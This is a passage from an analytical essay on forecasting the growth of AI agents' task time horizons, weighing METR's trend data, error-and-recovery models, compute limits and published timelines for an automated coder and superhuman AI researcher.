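Past horizons can't settle how horizons will grow. METR found that an exponential curve fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable models fit newer data about equally well and give very different forecasts.

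The next table shows how much the disagreement matters for the 167-hour task, using the Weibull curve with k = 0.6.

| Time per doubling | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months, then 10% less each time | August 2027 | March 2028 | February 2029 |
| Always 3.6 months | September 2027 | June 2028 | September 2030 |
| 7 months from now on | June 2028 | January 2030 | May 2034 |

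The dates for 50% success fall within ten months of each other, while those for 99% span more than five years. Taken literally, the curve in the first row would also reach an infinite horizon by November 2029, so such a curve can be useful only for a limited time.

#### Reasons to expect faster growth

Better recovery could make horizons grow faster than the mistake rate falls. The rate of fatal errors is the rate of all mistakes multiplied by the share that the agent never repairs. If the mistake rate and the unrepaired share each halve every 7.2 months, fatal errors halve every 3.6 months and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If each began halving every 3.6 months, the horizon would double every 1.8 months.

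If an agent can repair every mistake, its 50% horizon could become infinite. In the two-state recovery model, the chance of being on track, r/(e + r), stays above 50% on tasks of any length if the repair rate r is higher than the mistake rate e. But staying above 99% requires a repair rate at least 99 times the mistake rate, so an agent could have an unlimited 50% horizon and still be too unreliable for important work. In most projects, though, some mistakes can't be undone, which keeps the horizon finite.

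AI can also speed up the research that produces better agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities at the company are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. The public can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

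In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR as having seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

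AI-assisted research already accounts for part of the improvement in public models, so the recent trend includes some of the speedup. Horizons will grow faster than the trend only if the speedup keeps increasing, so it would be a mistake to halve METR's 3.6-month doubling time because of this report.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides that question into three links. Better AI must provide more research labour, more labour must produce more research progress even with the same computing power, and that progress must produce better AI. Davidson thinks the evidence for the first link has become much stronger. A twofold speedup without a shortage of computing power also rules out the most pessimistic views of the second link. But computing power could still limit progress later, and some improvements may work only in larger training runs.

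#### Reasons to expect slower growth

Some errors may not become rarer as models improve. An agent can't know about a requirement that nobody wrote down, and it can't take back an email. Suppose such errors ruin one project in every 1,000 hours of human time. They would account for only 4% of fatal errors at a 27-hour horizon, so nobody would notice them in today's data. If all other errors kept halving every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours in 10.7 months instead of 9.5, and 500 hours in 22 months instead of 15. It could never exceed 693 hours, and the 99% horizon could never exceed ten hours.

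Reinforcement learning also gets less feedback as tasks get longer. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, it can try a one-hour task every 15 minutes but needs 42 hours for a month-long one. At the 1.4% success rate calculated earlier, it would succeed about once in every 3,000 hours of running time. Developers can run attempts in parallel or reward finished subtasks, but each parallel run uses computing power, and rewarding a subtask requires a way to tell whether it was done correctly.

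The supply of computing power may also slow progress. Companies could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power, but once it uses most of that power, it can grow only as fast as the total. For example, if the computing power used for reinforcement learning grows tenfold a year and the total grows fourfold, reinforcement learning's share grows 2.5 times a year. It would go from 10% to all of the computing power in about two and a half years, or from 40% in one year.

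Waiting for parallel branches and for human reviewers doesn't lower a measured horizon, but it could slow the research that lengthens horizons. If human decisions that can't be sped up take a quarter of a research project's time, even infinitely fast agents would make the project at most four times faster.

### What do published forecasts assume about reliability?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, used to state its reliability assumption openly. Its model predicted when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut the required 80% horizon from three years of human work to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Kokotajlo estimated a doubling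 time of 4 months, and Eli Lifland estimated 4.5.

The 80% horizon is probably about 5 or 6 hours today. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach the required 2,000 hours, a working year, in the middle of 2029. Keeping the requirement at three working years would add only six months, so the choice between them matters less than whether growth speeds up.

In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said that relying on horizons has "huge weaknesses". They didn't know which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how much the trend would speed up. The three forecasters' median dates for an automated coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

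They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In their simplest version, Kokotajlo assumes a twofold speedup in August 2026 and expects an automated coder when the speedup reaches twentyfold. The amount by which the speedup exceeds 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes until May 2028 if it doubles every five months.

This method accounts for reliability indirectly, because time spent checking and repairing an agent's work reduces the speedup. It also makes the strong assumption that people will spend little time on review. By Amdahl's law, a twentyfold speedup is possible only if the work people still do, including review, takes no more than 5% of the original time. Agents could stay within that limit by making few errors or by catching most of them automatically.

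METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to shorten their forecasts in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

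None of the methods behind this forecast sets a required success rate, but each makes an implicit assumption about reliability.

| What the method extends | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | Implicit assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 | Errors in carrying out the research won't hold it back |
| Speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff correctly subtract the time they spend on AI's mistakes |
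| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | The last tasks to be automated won't need much more reliability |
| The group's full model, matched to METR's estimate | February 2027 | Research gains from AI continue to outweigh the cost of its errors |

The February 2027 date moves later if the model also has to match a smaller speedup of 1.2 times in May. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made some errors, but they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

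If METR's horizon trend continues, public models will have a 50% horizon of about 270 hours in November 2027. A system with that horizon would usually fail at a year-long research project if it did the whole project without checks. For the 2027 forecast to be right, horizons must therefore grow faster, the best private models must be well ahead of public ones, or researchers must divide projects into parts that agents can check. All three are plausible, and the Fermat project is a good example of the last.

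The view that growth will slow as reinforcement learning takes up more computing power relies on different assumptions: that companies improve reliability mainly through practice, and that practice will soon require much more computing power. In one version, growth in time horizons starts to slow in 2026 and returns to a doubling every seven months during 2027. METR's November result shows no sign of a slowdown yet. Growth could still slow for this reason at a different time, since the timing depends on how much computing power reinforcement learning already uses.

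### What does a horizon forecast leave out?

Even with a perfect forecast of the 50% horizon, we couldn't predict when agents will finish large projects. Cotra doubts that many large projects are long tasks in METR's sense. An hour-long debugging task may be impossible to divide usefully, but a team can split a year-long software project into pieces of a few weeks each. If every large project could be split this way, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size.

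Suppose an agent has an 80-hour horizon, and a project would take one person 960 hours. If the project is a single chain with no checks, and the hazard rate is constant, the agent has a 0.5^12, or about 0.02%, chance of success. Now suppose people can divide the project into twelve independent 80-hour parts, a perfect checker tests each one, and every retry has the same 50% chance of success. The agent will then complete all twelve parts, after 24 attempts on average.

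If agents work four times as fast as people, each attempt takes 20 hours. A part needs two attempts on average, or 40 hours, but the slowest of the twelve parts needs about five attempts, so the full set takes about 100 hours. This is another case of merge bias, caused by failures instead of slow work. The agent's horizon is 80 hours in both versions of the project, although one version almost never succeeds and the other takes about four days.

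Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because people on a team benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole project that written plans don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs this sense might itself be a two-month task, in which case agents would need a horizon of about 330 hours for the planning alone. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team of people would need, which would count a month of work that can be divided among people differently from a month of work that can't.

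A horizon also doesn't measure whether tasks tend to fail together. Suppose a company runs ten projects, each lasting a month and having an 80% chance of success. It should expect eight successes whether or not the failures are independent. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten projects fail is about one in ten million. If a flaw in a shared model causes either all of the projects to fail or none of them, that chance is 20%.

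Projects can also build on each other. If five projects each succeed 80% of the time, and each needs a sound result from the one before, all five succeed only 33% of the time. AI research often works this way, because a training method from one project becomes the starting point for the next. METR's tasks are self-contained, so its time horizons can't measure how often an undetected error in one project would spoil later ones.
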